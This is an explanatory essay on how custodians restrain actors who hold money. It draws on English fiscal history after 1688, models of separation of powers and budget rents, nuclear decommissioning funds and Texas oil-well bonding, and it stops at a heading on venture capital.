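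However, small shares make a custodian easier to bribe. If the chance of defeat is 0.9, a custodian with a hundredth of each expects to lose only 0.3 by consenting. A king who can force loans expects to gain several units from the war, so he could easily pay the custodian enough to consent. A custodian with three tenths of each would expect to lose 9, more than the king could afford to offer.

A veto also cannot make a reluctant king fight. When the king and the custodian must both agree, the lower of their thresholds applies. A custodian with equal shares lowers the threshold to 0.60 for a king who can force loans, but does not change it for a risk-averse king who stops at 0.41 because of his promise to repay.

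If a custodian blocks the wars that the country is likely to lose, the country should win more of the wars it fights. *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess* (Cox and Dincecco) found that European states were more likely to win once parliaments could audit their budgets, but these states also spent more on their wars, so more careful choices may explain only part of the result. *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) describes a historical parallel to an overcautious custodian, in which parliaments were reluctant to grant war taxes because the monarch alone controlled the spending. In the model, a parliament that expects the king to spend the money on his own aims has a small *a*, and so a low threshold.

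Equal shares are best for the country when the only choice is whether to fight. Jackson and Morelli found that they may not be best if one country can pay another to keep the peace. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. A war costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A leader with a ratio of 1 would not attack, but would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. A leader with a ratio of 3 would attack unless paid, so a country with such a leader receives 10 without fighting. If both countries choose leaders with a ratio of 3, no payment can prevent the war. A country might therefore gain from an aggressive decision-maker, but only if its rival has a more cautious one and both sides will honour the deal.

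The shares of gains and costs can take forms other than money, such as keeping or losing office. Cox argued that the main achievement of the settlement after 1688 was to make the king's advisers answer for all the consequences of royal policy. If the king rewards an adviser for victories and nobody can punish him for defeats, the adviser has a high ratio of gains to costs. If Parliament can remove him after a failed war, his share of the costs rises and his threshold falls. But if he would also gain little from a victory, he may advise against wars that the nation should fight.

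## What Parliament gained control of in England after 1688

In the winter of 1688–89, James II lost the English throne, and Parliament gave it to William III and Mary II on new terms. Scholars still disagree about which of these terms changed how the government raised and spent money. North and Weingast emphasised Parliament's veto over changes to existing agreements. A king who wanted to alter the terms of a loan now needed the consent of Parliament, which represented wealth holders, so lenders could believe his promise to repay.

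In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) gave more weight to ministerial responsibility, under which the king could act only through ministers whom Parliament could force out by refusing him money. Cox also placed Parliament's veto earlier, when the government took on new debt rather than when it might default. In the first account, the Revolution made the king's promises enforceable, while in Cox's it gave Parliament, as custodian, control over the money and through it over the people who spent it.

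### How the Stuarts got round Parliament

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, depended on Parliament for new taxes but disliked the conditions that came with them, so they looked for money elsewhere. According to North and Weingast, James I and Charles I sold the Crown's remaining lands, which covered each year's shortfall but reduced their future income. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number, but he sold so many more that the price had fallen to £220 by 1622.

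The early Stuarts also forced people to lend. In 1617 James borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In 1626 the Crown imprisoned leading citizens who refused to lend, or pressed them into service abroad. These loans looked increasingly like taxes, but the Crown did not need Parliament's consent for them because it called them loans.

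Parliament's refusals to grant money made the king search harder for other sources. In the 1630s, Charles I collected higher customs duties without Parliament's consent, and these almost allowed him to manage without it. By 1660, after a civil war, all taxation legally required Parliament's approval, but the later Stuarts still found ways around this. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt, an event known as the Stop of the Exchequer. Cox treats this as part of a plan to escape Parliament's financial control, since Charles had also signed a secret treaty with Louis XIV of France.

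A king could also try to control Parliament from within. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many of the boroughs that elected members of Parliament. These boroughs then elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the party that had opposed the Crown.

The reforms after 1688 tried to block all of these routes. The Bill of Rights (1689) forbade a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, so the king could not easily crush Parliament by force. In 1690 Parliament reversed the court judgment that had taken away the City of London's charter. Parliament also began to grant the king money for shorter periods to stop him from ruling without it.

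### Grants of money that ran out

Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, argue that the settlement contained very few new formal rules. The Declaration of Rights said only that Parliament should meet frequently. A statute from the reign of Edward III, three centuries earlier, had already called for a meeting every year, but kings had not kept to it. Yet Parliament has met every year since 1689, and its sessions soon averaged 112 days, almost double their earlier length. Pincus and Robinson cite the historian Clayton Roberts, who argued that no act of 1689 guaranteed these meetings and that the king called them because he needed money.

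William had to keep seeking Parliament's agreement because it granted him money only for short periods. Charles II and James II had received the customs duties for life, but Parliament granted them to William for six months, another six months, one year, four years and then five years. Each time a grant ran out, he stood to lose more than a fifth of his revenue unless Parliament renewed it. The Bill of Rights also made it illegal to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it.

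Cox measured how much of each king's income Parliament could threaten to end. Suppose a king has a permanent income of *P* and a further income of *T* that Parliament can end in *n* years. If he discounts future money at a rate *r*, the threat as a share of his income is:

*T*(1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ/(*P* + *T*)

William's total income was about £2.90 million a year, of which Cox counted £0.69 million as permanent. Parliament could therefore end the other £2.21 million. Discounted for one year at 10 per cent, this is worth about £2.01 million, or 69 per cent of his income. The equivalent share for James II was 7 per cent.

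The comparison may overstate the change, because William was fighting a war with France and some of his taxes would probably have been temporary under any king. But Cox may also have understated the change by assuming that all of William's temporary income would last a year, when Parliament could have ended some of it sooner.

### A veto over new debt

A king who can borrow freely can escape the control that short grants give Parliament. He can spend the loan before Parliament has a say in its purpose, then leave Parliament to choose between raising taxes to repay it and letting the lenders go unpaid. In 1682 the House of Commons resolved that anyone who lent to the Crown without its authority would be an enemy of Parliament. William still refused to accept this limit on his borrowing until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of his customs grants was about to expire. Cox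 dates England's national debt from this bargain.

Parliament made lending to the king without its approval unattractive, though it did not ban such loans. One early act of William and Mary's reign allowed people to lend up to £370,000 on the security of the tax it granted, at no more than 6 per cent interest. Each lender received a receipt and an order for repayment. People could still lend the king money beyond this total, but they received neither document and were repaid only after the lenders who had them. Lenders had reason to care about this difference, because the Stop of the Exchequer had spared debts that Parliament had authorised.

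Cox used the acts that granted the Crown money to estimate the loans that Parliament authorised each year. Under Charles II (from 1672) and James II, these averaged about 5 per cent of the Crown's annual income. They rose to 75 per cent in the first years of William and Mary's reign, and were still 46 per cent in 1699–1700, after the war had ended.

In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a new loan to form the Bank of England. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. North and Weingast stress that the Bank also gave the government more to lose by defaulting, because it handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying it interest.

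They see Parliament's powers over existing loans as a veto over default. Cox replies that such a veto is logically impossible when the tax set aside for a loan raises too little, because the default then results from a failure to act, which a veto cannot stop. Suppose lenders are owed 100 and the tax raises only 70. Paying the other 30 requires a new tax, which needs the consent of the Crown, the Commons and the Lords. If any of them refuses, the lenders lose 30 without anyone passing an act to default.

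North and Weingast's argument is stronger when the tax backing a loan raises enough to repay it and the king wants to spend the money on something else, because he then needs Parliament's permission to change the terms. This was the situation for more loans after 1698, when a fund was set up to cover shortfalls.

### Why Parliament needed more than a veto

If Parliament granted the king £1 million for the navy, he could spend it on an army abroad. Parliament would already have used its veto over the grant, and it might not discover the change until the money was gone. If it expected this, it would grant less, even when it wanted a larger navy. Cox therefore argued that Parliament had to specify what the money was for, find out how the king spent it, and punish misuse.

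After 1688 Parliament wrote much more detailed instructions into its grants and audited the government more often. In 1691 it created a commission to examine the public accounts, including the cost of the war. North and Weingast called the right to audit new, but Pincus and Robinson point to earlier examples in 1624, 1644 and 1667. Cox agrees that many of the reforms had precedents, but he thinks the instructions and audits would have been wasted effort without a credible way to punish.

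Parliament could depose a king, but this risked civil war and was a poor response to a misspent grant. It could also refuse him money, but cutting off funds while troops were in the field might lose the war. The king knew this, so he might not believe a threat to do it.

Parliament could withhold money until the king dismissed a minister it objected to. The king had to act on advice, and a particular minister had to answer for that advice, so ministers could no longer excuse themselves by saying that the king had given the order.

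Parliament might be able to influence policy through the king's ministers even if he would ignore a direct demand. Suppose the king sees a one-in-five chance that Parliament will cut off his funds, in which case he would lose 50. He then expects to lose 10 by defying Parliament, so he will give up a minister who is worth 5 to him but not a war that is worth 20. The next minister knows what happened to the last one, and so has a reason to refuse to carry out a policy that Parliament might punish.

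Two procedural changes helped establish the system. After 1693 ministers controlled the committees that wrote the bills granting money, and from 1706 only ministers could propose new charges on the public revenue. Parliament could therefore ask a minister to defend each new item of spending. The 1706 rule also limited Parliament, because ordinary members could refuse a proposal but could not propose spending themselves.

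The poet John Dryden had seen how much a king would lose under such a system. In 1681 he wrote that a king who must always act on counsel "can neither do wrong nor right".

### The threat of a shutdown

Cox, in *Marketing Sovereign Promises* (2016), applied the same argument to the government's promises about spending. A draft of the book's first chapter, *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, explains that England first had an annual budget for the armed forces set by statute after the Revolution. If Parliament did not pass a new budget, the government lost its legal authority to spend money on the forces, which Cox calls a government shutdown.

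Parliament's threat to withhold money depends on what happens when it and the executive cannot agree. If last year's budget continues automatically, the executive can reject Parliament's conditions and keep spending. If the authority to spend lapses, the executive has to return to Parliament every year, and Parliament can stop the money by passing nothing. Failure to agree therefore strengthens Parliament when an army needs a new budget, although it hurts lenders when a loan depends on a new tax.

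Many later constitutions also required an annual vote on the budget, but several did not provide for a shutdown if the vote failed. Cox reports that revenue grew substantially more in European countries that adopted both the shutdown rule and ministerial responsibility. These countries may have differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the growth the rules caused.

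### Taxes, loans and interest rates

Between 1665 and 1685, tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year and declined slightly. They had more than doubled from that average by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Long-term government debt was zero until 1693, then reached £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Cox takes these increases as evidence that Parliament was much more willing to provide money once it had some control over how it was spent.

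The tax series after 1688 comes from the historian Patrick O'Brien, who instead attributes England's financial success mostly to technical and administrative changes that built up gradually from the Civil War onwards. Cox answers that better tax collection did not increase receipts in the two decades before the Revolution. This is a strong argument against a purely administrative explanation, although the earlier improvements may have made it possible to collect the new taxes once Parliament approved them.

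The effects of the reforms are harder to separate from those of the war with France, which began at almost the same time and gave Parliament a separate reason to raise taxes. Receipts stayed high after the peace of 1697, but the government then had war debts to service. Receipts had already doubled more than a decade before the 1706 rule, so short grants, audits and the war probably explain more of the early rise than a fully developed system of ministerial responsibility does, despite Cox's emphasis on ministers.

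Interest rates are the main evidence against a sudden gain in credibility. North and Weingast show that the government paid 14 per cent on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and 3 per cent in the 1730s. The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh compared England with its rivals and found that its rates did not fall to the lowest on the continent, such as the Dutch rates, until about 1730. They concluded that institutional reform does not lower a government's borrowing costs in the short run.

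Cox argues that the amount lent is better evidence than the interest rate. A higher rate gives an untrustworthy king more reason to default, so lenders may protect themselves by lending less, or only for short periods. Before 1693 nobody voluntarily made long-term loans to the Crown, so there is no earlier long-term rate for comparison. The cost of such loans fell from 13.5 per cent in 1694 to 8.5 per cent in 1699. Cox's explanation fits the figures, but a large increase in lending during a major war also reflects how much the government wanted to borrow.

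Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, found that borrowing costs depended on which party controlled Parliament. The Whigs supported the Bank of England and the land taxes that serviced the debt, while the Tories opposed the land tax and a large government debt. When the Tories took over the ministry and won a large majority in the Commons in 1710, Bank of England shares fell by 20 per cent in about four months. The government also had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company, without giving the creditors a choice.

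Stasavage estimated that between 1690 and 1730 the government borrowed at interest rates about 2 percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. The estimate allows for inflation, the amount borrowed and the downward trend in rates, but it is based on a small number of loans. Rates also fell after the Whigs returned to power in 1714–15, when England was no longer at war.

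If Stasavage is right, Parliament's veto protected lenders only when the people who held it wanted it to. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the Commons, and most Whig members were landowners who could have cut their own taxes by defaulting. He argues that these landowners supported repayment as part of an alliance in which financiers backed them on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne.

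Cox's draft book chapter gives another reason for the high rates. Much of the early debt was backed by too little tax revenue or ranked behind other debts, because Parliament would not grant long-term taxes until it controlled how the government spent them. In this account, lenders trusted Parliament to keep its promises but knew that some of the debt was poorly secured.

North and Weingast also argued that the Revolution made private property safer. *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, an encyclopedia entry, calls this claim more contentious. If owners had faced less risk, the return on land and similar assets should have fallen, but critics found no fall. Cox accepts that most property was already secure. He thinks the Stuarts mainly threatened Parliament's rights, and that the Revolution made more difference to people who needed the state's permission to build, such as investors in roads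 and rivers.

### Did England choose its wars better?

If moral hazard was the underlying problem, the main test of the reforms is whether England fought fewer foolish wars. Cox's evidence on taxes, loans and control of the armed forces shows that Parliament gained power over the means of fighting, but not that it used this power to choose wars well.

The reforms also made it easier to fight wars. North and Weingast note that William accepted the new arrangements partly because they let him launch a major war against France. Government spending rose from about £1.8 million in 1688 to £7.9 million in 1697, and England was at war again from 1702 to 1713. These could have been good decisions, since Parliament may have agreed to pay for the wars because it thought they were worth the cost. Cox and Dincecco found a link between audits and victories, which is consistent with this explanation but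 does not prove it.

A custodian of funds will consent to bad wars if it bears too little of their cost, so it matters who paid for England's wars. Landowners in Parliament paid the land tax, which gave them a reason to be careful. However, the government also secured its loans on duties on imports and other goods, and people outside Parliament helped to pay those duties.

A direct test would compare the wars England fought with those its ministers considered and rejected, using the odds as the ministers saw them at the time. It would also have to separate the effect of better choices from that of larger armies, since a country with a larger army can win a war that was not worth fighting.

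## Why dividing a budget between two bodies can restrain both or neither

After 1688 the English king and Parliament had to agree before the government could spend. But the people on both sides had their own interests, and two bodies that share power may both help themselves at the public's expense. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argued in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* that dividing power can still protect voters, who cannot discipline politicians well enough through elections alone. For this to work, they argued, the executive and the legislature must have conflicting interests and need each other's agreement, so that each disciplines the other.

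The concern is *rents*, meaning public resources that politicians divert to their own purposes. Rents include the proceeds of corruption and money for a political party, but also spending that serves a politician's private agenda and that voters see as waste.

### One politician who decides everything

A small example shows how elections limit rents, although its rules and numbers are not those of Persson and colleagues. Suppose a president can raise up to 100 a year in tax, and public services cost 40. Each year runs as follows:

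1. Voters decide how much the president may keep for himself and still win re-election.
2. The president raises taxes, pays for services and keeps what he chooses.
3. Voters see what he kept, then re-elect him or replace him for good.

The president values each year's income at 0.8 of the previous year's, so if he keeps *r* every year, his post is worth 5*r* to him. He could instead raise 100, spend nothing on services, keep all of it and lose office. To prevent this, voters have to let him keep at least 20 a year, so that 5*r* is at least 100. A stricter standard that allowed him only 10 would backfire, because his post would be worth 50 and he would take the 100 and leave.

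### Two bodies that draw on the same fund

Now suppose the president and an assembly can each take tax revenue without the other's consent. If voters allow each of them *r* a year, either one could take the remaining 100 − *r* and lose office. Each behaves only if:

5*r* ≥ 100 − *r*

This requires *r* to be at least 16.7, so total rents are 33.3 a year, compared with 20 when the president ruled alone. The total is higher because voters have to pay two bodies for restraint, each of which could take most of the same money. With five such bodies, total rents would be about 56.

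Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1996) warned in *Separation of Powers and Accountability* that separation of powers can harm voters if it creates a common-pool problem, in which several parties draw on one fund and each ignores what its withdrawals cost the others. A second body that can also draw on the fund is another actor for voters to restrain rather than a custodian.

### Two bodies that must agree

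Requiring consent removes the common-pool problem but may do nothing else. Suppose the president writes the budget and the assembly can reject it. If it does, an ordinary budget goes ahead and both keep their posts. If voters allow each of them 8 a year, each post is worth 40. The president can instead propose a budget that takes all 100, giving 45 to the assembly and keeping 55. Both then lose office, but each gets more than the 40 its post was worth.

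Voters can prevent this by allowing the two bodies 20 a year between them, say 10 each. The president would then have to pay the assembly 50 for its consent and would keep only 50, which is what his own post is worth. Total rents return to 20 a year, the same as under one politician. As long as the president and the assembly can divide the rents in the same document that authorises those rents, they can act as a single body.

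### One body sets the total and another divides it

A two-stage budget makes that bargain harder to strike. The president decides how much to raise, and the assembly then decides how to divide it. No money reaches anyone until both have acted.

Suppose voters re-elect the president only if he sets the total budget at 50, and the assembly only if it spends 40 of that on services. The assembly can keep 10 a year, which is worth 50 over time, or take the whole 50 once and lose office, so it gains nothing by looting. The president could raise the total to 100, but the assembly would take all the money. He therefore keeps the total at 50 as long as he values his post, perhaps for its salary.

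| Arrangement | Rents per year | Tax per year |
|---|---|---|
| The president decides everything | 20 | 60 |
| Each body takes what it wants | 33.3 | 73.3 |
| Both must approve one budget, and can share the spoils | 20 | 60 |
| The president sets the total and the assembly divides it | 10 | 50 |

Rents fall in the two-stage budget because the body that divides the money can steal no more than the president has raised, and the president gets no share of the rents that he could increase by raising more. Persson and colleagues argue in their 1996 paper that voters can play the two bodies against each other by aligning the interests of the weaker body, here the president, with their own.

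The assembly might offer the president 30 if he raises the total to 100. But he has to set the total first, after which the assembly has no reason to pay him, and no court would enforce the deal. The commitment problem that Acemoglu described as preventing good bargains between rulers and citizens is useful here, because it stops politicians from making a harmful deal with each other. This protection lasts only while the two bodies have no other way to enforce a side deal.

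*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) presents a simple model in which rents fall to zero. The president proposes taxes, payments to rich and poor citizens, and rents for himself and a legislator. The legislator can change only how the two politicians divide the rents, and would take them all, so the president proposes none. In the example above, the assembly still gets 10 because it can also take the 40 meant for services. If it couldn't touch that money, voters would not have to allow it anything. How well a two-stage budget works therefore depends partly on whether the body that divides the money can divert all of it or only what is left after required spending.

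### When a second veto changes nothing

Political scientists use the term *veto player*, associated with George Tsebelis, for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The effect of adding a veto player depends on what it wants and on what happens if the players don't agree.

Suppose a country spends 50 on its army, the president wants to spend 80, and spending stays at 50 unless the assembly accepts his proposal. An assembly that wants to spend 60 would accept anything up to 70, because 70 is as close to 60 as 50 is, so the president would propose 70. An assembly that wants to spend 40 would refuse any increase. But an assembly that also wants to spend 80 would approve 80, and the president would spend as much as he would have without needing its approval.

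Adding vetoes does not necessarily help. If the first assembly has already limited the president to 70, a senate that wants 90 would also accept 70, so its veto makes no difference, and neither would the vetoes of ten more senates like it.

In Grossman and Helpman's model (*Separation of Powers and the Budget Process*, 2006), a legislature can cap total spending and require the executive to fund particular projects. If both serve the same groups of citizens, the legislature may still pass such a law, but it will set the cap at or above the most the executive would ever spend and list only projects the executive would fund anyway. They suggest that this may describe a parliamentary system in which one party holds a majority and chooses the prime minister. A legal spending limit is therefore weak evidence that anyone is restraining the executive.

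### When the spender knows more

In Grossman and Helpman's model, the legislature has to write the budget before anyone knows which projects will be most useful, and the executive finds out before it spends. If the legislature specifies every amount, the executive can't use what it learns, but if the legislature leaves the executive free, the executive will favour its own supporters.

Their equations allow a worked case. Ten districts share all taxes equally. A minister serves districts A and B, while the majority in the legislature serves A, B, C and D. Spending *g* on a project gives its district a benefit of 2*k*√*g*, where *k* measures how productive the project is. A body whose districts pay a share *s* of all taxes wants to spend:

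*g* = (*k*/*s*)²

At this amount, the last unit of spending benefits the district as much as it costs the body's districts in tax. The minister's districts pay 20% of all taxes and the legislature's pay 40%, so the minister wants to spend four times as much as the legislature does on any project in A or B.

Suppose *k* is 2 for the project in one of these two districts and 1 in the other, and only the minister will learn which is which. The table compares three laws the legislature could pass for A and B.

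| Law | Spent on the better project | Spent on the other | Net benefit to the legislature's districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| A fixed amount for each project | 14.1 | 14.1 | 11.25 |
| A cap of 31.25 on the total | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

The cap works best because the minister and the legislature disagree only about the total. Both want A and B to benefit, so once the total is fixed, the minister divides it as the legislature would. The legislature still has to require spending on C and D, where the minister would otherwise spend nothing, and choose those amounts without knowing how productive the projects will be.

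The cap works perfectly here because the legislature knows that one project will be good and the other mediocre, even though it doesn't know which is which. In Grossman and Helpman's general model, both might turn out good or both mediocre, so the legislature doesn't know the best total either. A cap then blocks some spending the legislature would have wanted and allows some it would not.

The cap is less useful when the executive serves more people than the legislature does. Suppose a president serves all ten districts and the legislature serves four. Any money the legislature leaves to the president's discretion may go to the other six. Grossman and Helpman show that the legislature will fix every amount if the ratio of the president's share of taxes to the legislature's share is greater than the ratio of the highest productivity to the lowest. Here the tax ratio is 2.5, and if productivity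 ranges from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5, the productivity ratio is 2. The legislature therefore requires spending of about 14 in each of its four districts and forbids any other spending. It would leave the president some discretion if the president's constituency were only slightly wider than its own.

In this case the legislature fully controls the president's spending, but the result is bad for the country. A president free to spend for everyone would spend between 1 and 4 in each of the ten districts, or at most 40 in total. The legislature spends 56 on four districts, while the other six pay 60 per cent of the bill and receive nothing.

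*The Economics of Split-Ticket Voting in Representative Democracies* (Chari, Jones and Marimon, 1997) also models a government that spreads taxes evenly but concentrates the benefits. In the model, total spending is too high only if the president has limited powers. A legislature is therefore not necessarily the better body to control the budget, since it may be the one that needs restraining.

### Deadlock, delay and blame

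If the parties fail to agree, a veto leaves the default in place. In the army example, a president who wants 80 and an assembly that wants 40 leave spending at 50, even if an invasion has made 50 dangerously low and the assembly has misjudged the threat. Two bodies that both want more may still lose time arguing over how much. Gratton and Morelli point out that checks may erode in a crisis such as the COVID-19 pandemic, because voters demand swift action or governments use emergency powers to bypass parliament. A custodian that acts too slowly in an emergency may therefore lose its veto.

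Separation may also provide too little of the public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads or defence, so a smaller budget is not necessarily better. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) compares a presidential system with a parliamentary one, in which the governing majority has more reason to stay together. The paper's parliamentary system wastes more money but comes closer to providing enough public goods.

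Shared power also makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame. Suppose the president and assembly draw on the same fund, as before, but voters who see that money is missing can identify the culprit only half the time. A body that loots then has an even chance of staying in office. To deter both from looting, voters would have to allow each of them rents of 25 a year instead of 16.7, which would raise total rents from 33.3 to 50. This is less of a problem with a two-stage budget, because voters can hold the president responsible for the total and the assembly for its division.

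Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik identified another drawback: politicians with few rents are cheaper to bribe. Suppose a president's satisfaction equals the square root of his private income, and he would need one more unit of satisfaction to abandon a policy that helps the poor. If he has no private income, a bribe of 1 is enough. If he already takes rents of 36, the bribe has to be 13, and if lowering taxes on the rich reduced his rents, they would also have to make up the loss. Poor voters might therefore prefer a president who takes some money for himself but is too expensive for the rich to bribe.

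Acemoglu and colleagues used this argument to explain why Latin American voters approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents, with 72 per cent in favour in Venezuela in 1999, 64 per cent in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 per cent in Bolivia in 2009. They found that supporters of these reforms often wanted to break an oligarchy's control, but acknowledged that the presidents never explicitly said in their speeches that checks make politicians cheaper to buy. A president who wants more power also has a reason to blame an oligarchy for obstructing him, so these cases fit the theory but give it little independent support.

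### What a custodian needs

A custodian must want something different from the actor, at least about the decision in question. Delegation was safe because the legislature and the minister agreed about how to divide money between A and B, and the cap was useful because they disagreed about the total. But a difference between what the custodian and the actor want does not always produce restraint. A custodian that gains from the actor's project but bears little of its cost will approve too much, as in the model of the king's wars. One that serves only four districts in ten may overspend on its own supporters while tightly restricting spending on everyone else.

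The custodian's consent must also be necessary in practice. Lienert (2005), in *Who Controls the Budget*, found no strong linear relationship between a legislature's budget powers and its separation from the executive, because electoral systems, second chambers, legal limits and agreements between parties also matter. A country can thus have a clear constitutional separation and a legislature with little say over money. Streb and Saporiti (2003), in *Separation of powers and political budget cycles*, modeled governments that change the mix of spending before an election to look more competent. Effective checks curb this practice in the model, but the result depends on who actually has the power to propose a budget and what happens if the other side rejects it.

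Finally, the custodian needs enough information for the decision it controls, which may be much less than the actor has. A legislature that can judge the right total for A and B does not need to know which project is better. But if it has to set the total without knowing what the projects are worth, it may block good spending or let bad spending through.

Persson and colleagues concluded that, with appropriate checks and balances, separation of powers helps voters learn what politicians know. For example, suppose services cost either 30 or 40, and only the politicians know which. A president who decides both the size of the budget and how to divide it can claim that services cost 40 when they cost 30, and keep the difference. A president who sets only the total gains nothing from exaggerating, although the assembly that divides the money would like him to.

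## Deposits held by others and money released in stages

A custodian can constrain an actor without controlling its whole budget. It can take a deposit before a risky activity starts and hold the money to pay for any harm the activity causes, or release the actor's funds in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue. In both cases, the actor still runs the project.

### Decommissioning a nuclear plant

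A nuclear plant earns nothing after it closes, but somebody then has to dismantle it and deal with the radioactive waste. By then the operator may have paid out its profits and have too little left for anyone to recover the cost from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, therefore requires the operator to arrange the money before the plant starts running. According to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning*, the arrangement may be a trust fund or a guarantee from the operator's parent company. The operator must also report on its funding at least once every two years.

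A parent company's guarantee is still a promise, and the parent may fail too. With prepayment, the operator hands over the money itself. The NRC rule requires the operator to put cash or liquid assets into an account "segregated from licensee assets and outside the administrative control of the licensee". The operator's subsidiaries and affiliates may not control the account either, so the operator can't move the money to a sister company and spend it there.

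Few operators could deposit the whole sum on the first day. A similar rule for stores of spent nuclear fuel, published by FindLaw, lets the operator build up a fund through payments made at least once a year, while an insurer or other guarantor covers the rest. If the clean-up will cost 100 and the fund holds 30, the guarantee has to cover the other 70. The trustee must be a government agency, or an institution whose trust business a government agency regulates and examines.

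Chan Robles' *18 C.F.R. Subpart E* reproduces the rules of a second regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, on what the money may pay for. Unless the commission expressly agrees, the operator may spend it only on decommissioning that particular plant and on the fund's own taxes and expenses, so it cannot borrow from the fund in a bad year or use it to build another plant.

These protections depend on the wording of each trust agreement. NRC staff used to review the agreements one at a time when a plant changed hands, and attached conditions where they saw a need. In 1999 the commissioners asked for a general rule requiring every agreement to be in a form acceptable to the NRC (Federal Register, 2002).

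In *Decommissioning Planning* (Federal Register, 2011), the NRC argued that its funding requirements also give operators a "great incentive to minimize contamination", because a cleaner site needs less money. This argument is strongest when the operator estimates the cost for its own site. The NRC also lets operators calculate the minimum funding with a general formula, and careful work may then save an operator nothing until the clean-up begins.

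A trust suits decommissioning because the expense is certain to arise and engineers can estimate it. An accident might never happen, or it might cost many times what the operator could deposit. The decommissioning fund offers little protection against accident costs because it is meant for cleaning up the plant, not for compensating neighbours.

### The size of the deposit

Suppose an oil well costs 50 to drill, earns 70 and costs 30 to plug safely at the end. The well loses 10 overall, so no one should drill it. But a firm that can go bankrupt and leave the plugging to the state makes 20, so it drills.

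Now suppose the firm must first post a deposit, which it gets back if it plugs the well. A deposit of 15 is too small, because the firm can abandon the well, lose the deposit and still make 5. Any deposit above 20 makes the firm decline the project.

If the well earned 90, it would be worth drilling, but a deposit of 25 would not make the firm plug it, because the firm would have to spend 30 to recover 25. The deposit would have to exceed 30 to make plugging worthwhile. Even the smaller deposit would help repair the harm, though, because the state would keep 25 towards the cost of plugging, whereas it would get nothing from fining a bankrupt firm.

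### Oil and gas producers in Texas

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of a 2001 Texas law that required every oil and gas producer to have a bond, which is a guarantee that an outside company will pay if the producer does not. A bond costs the producer a premium but ties up less of its cash than a deposit. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the premium according to the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The law therefore gave insurers a reason to find out which producers were dangerous.

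The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* shows that firms with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases. He could therefore compare firms that had to obtain a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

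Firms whose renewal fell just after the rule took effect were about 5 percentage points more likely to leave the industry, compared with a normal rate of about 10 or 11 per cent. The smallest firms account for most of this increase. The table gives the percentage of firms that left in each March-to-February year.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
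| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Firms in the smallest fifth had revenues below about $27,000 a year, while those in the largest fifth had more than $1 million. The American Economic Association says the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry. Among the smallest 80 per cent of firms, output fell by about 5 per cent once a firm had its bond. Boomhower found no measurable fall at renewal in the three years before or the three years after. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost production stopped.

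Environmental results also improved. Firms that left the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month without plugging them before the rule, and about 3 a month afterwards. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23 per cent. Small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of the water protection rules, while large drillers showed no meaningful change.

The evidence about which firms left is stronger than the evidence about pollution because it compares similar firms that faced the rule in different months. The pollution evidence mostly compares the years before the rule with the years after it. Oil prices rose after the rule, which would have given firms another reason to keep their wells. Large drillers didn't change, which makes it less likely that a general trend explains the whole improvement. Part of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling, so it doesn't show that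 every remaining firm became more careful.

The bonds did not solve the problem permanently. *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (Oil & Gas Watch) put the number of abandoned wells without a known or solvent owner at more than 12,000 in April 2026, up 37 per cent in a year. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reported that the bill for plugging and cleaning them up had reached a record $202 million, because there were more wells, they were deeper and the work cost more. A bond set for shallow wells at old prices will not cover these higher costs. By contrast, the NRC requires operators to describe how they will adjust their cost estimate and funding over the life of the plant.

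Firms can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it first. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells with low revenue were especially likely to change hands, often to firms with lower revenue. The transferred wells kept producing similar amounts but were less likely to be plugged. In the earlier Texas result, production moved to larger firms, but that was after a new requirement forced weak firms to find cover, while this study describes ordinary sales across the country. A seller gains by passing a liability to a buyer that is unlikely to pay it, unless the buyer must first post enough money. The NRC's prepayment rule deals with this by requiring the deposit before a licence changes hands as well as before a plant opens.

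### Venture capital in rounds

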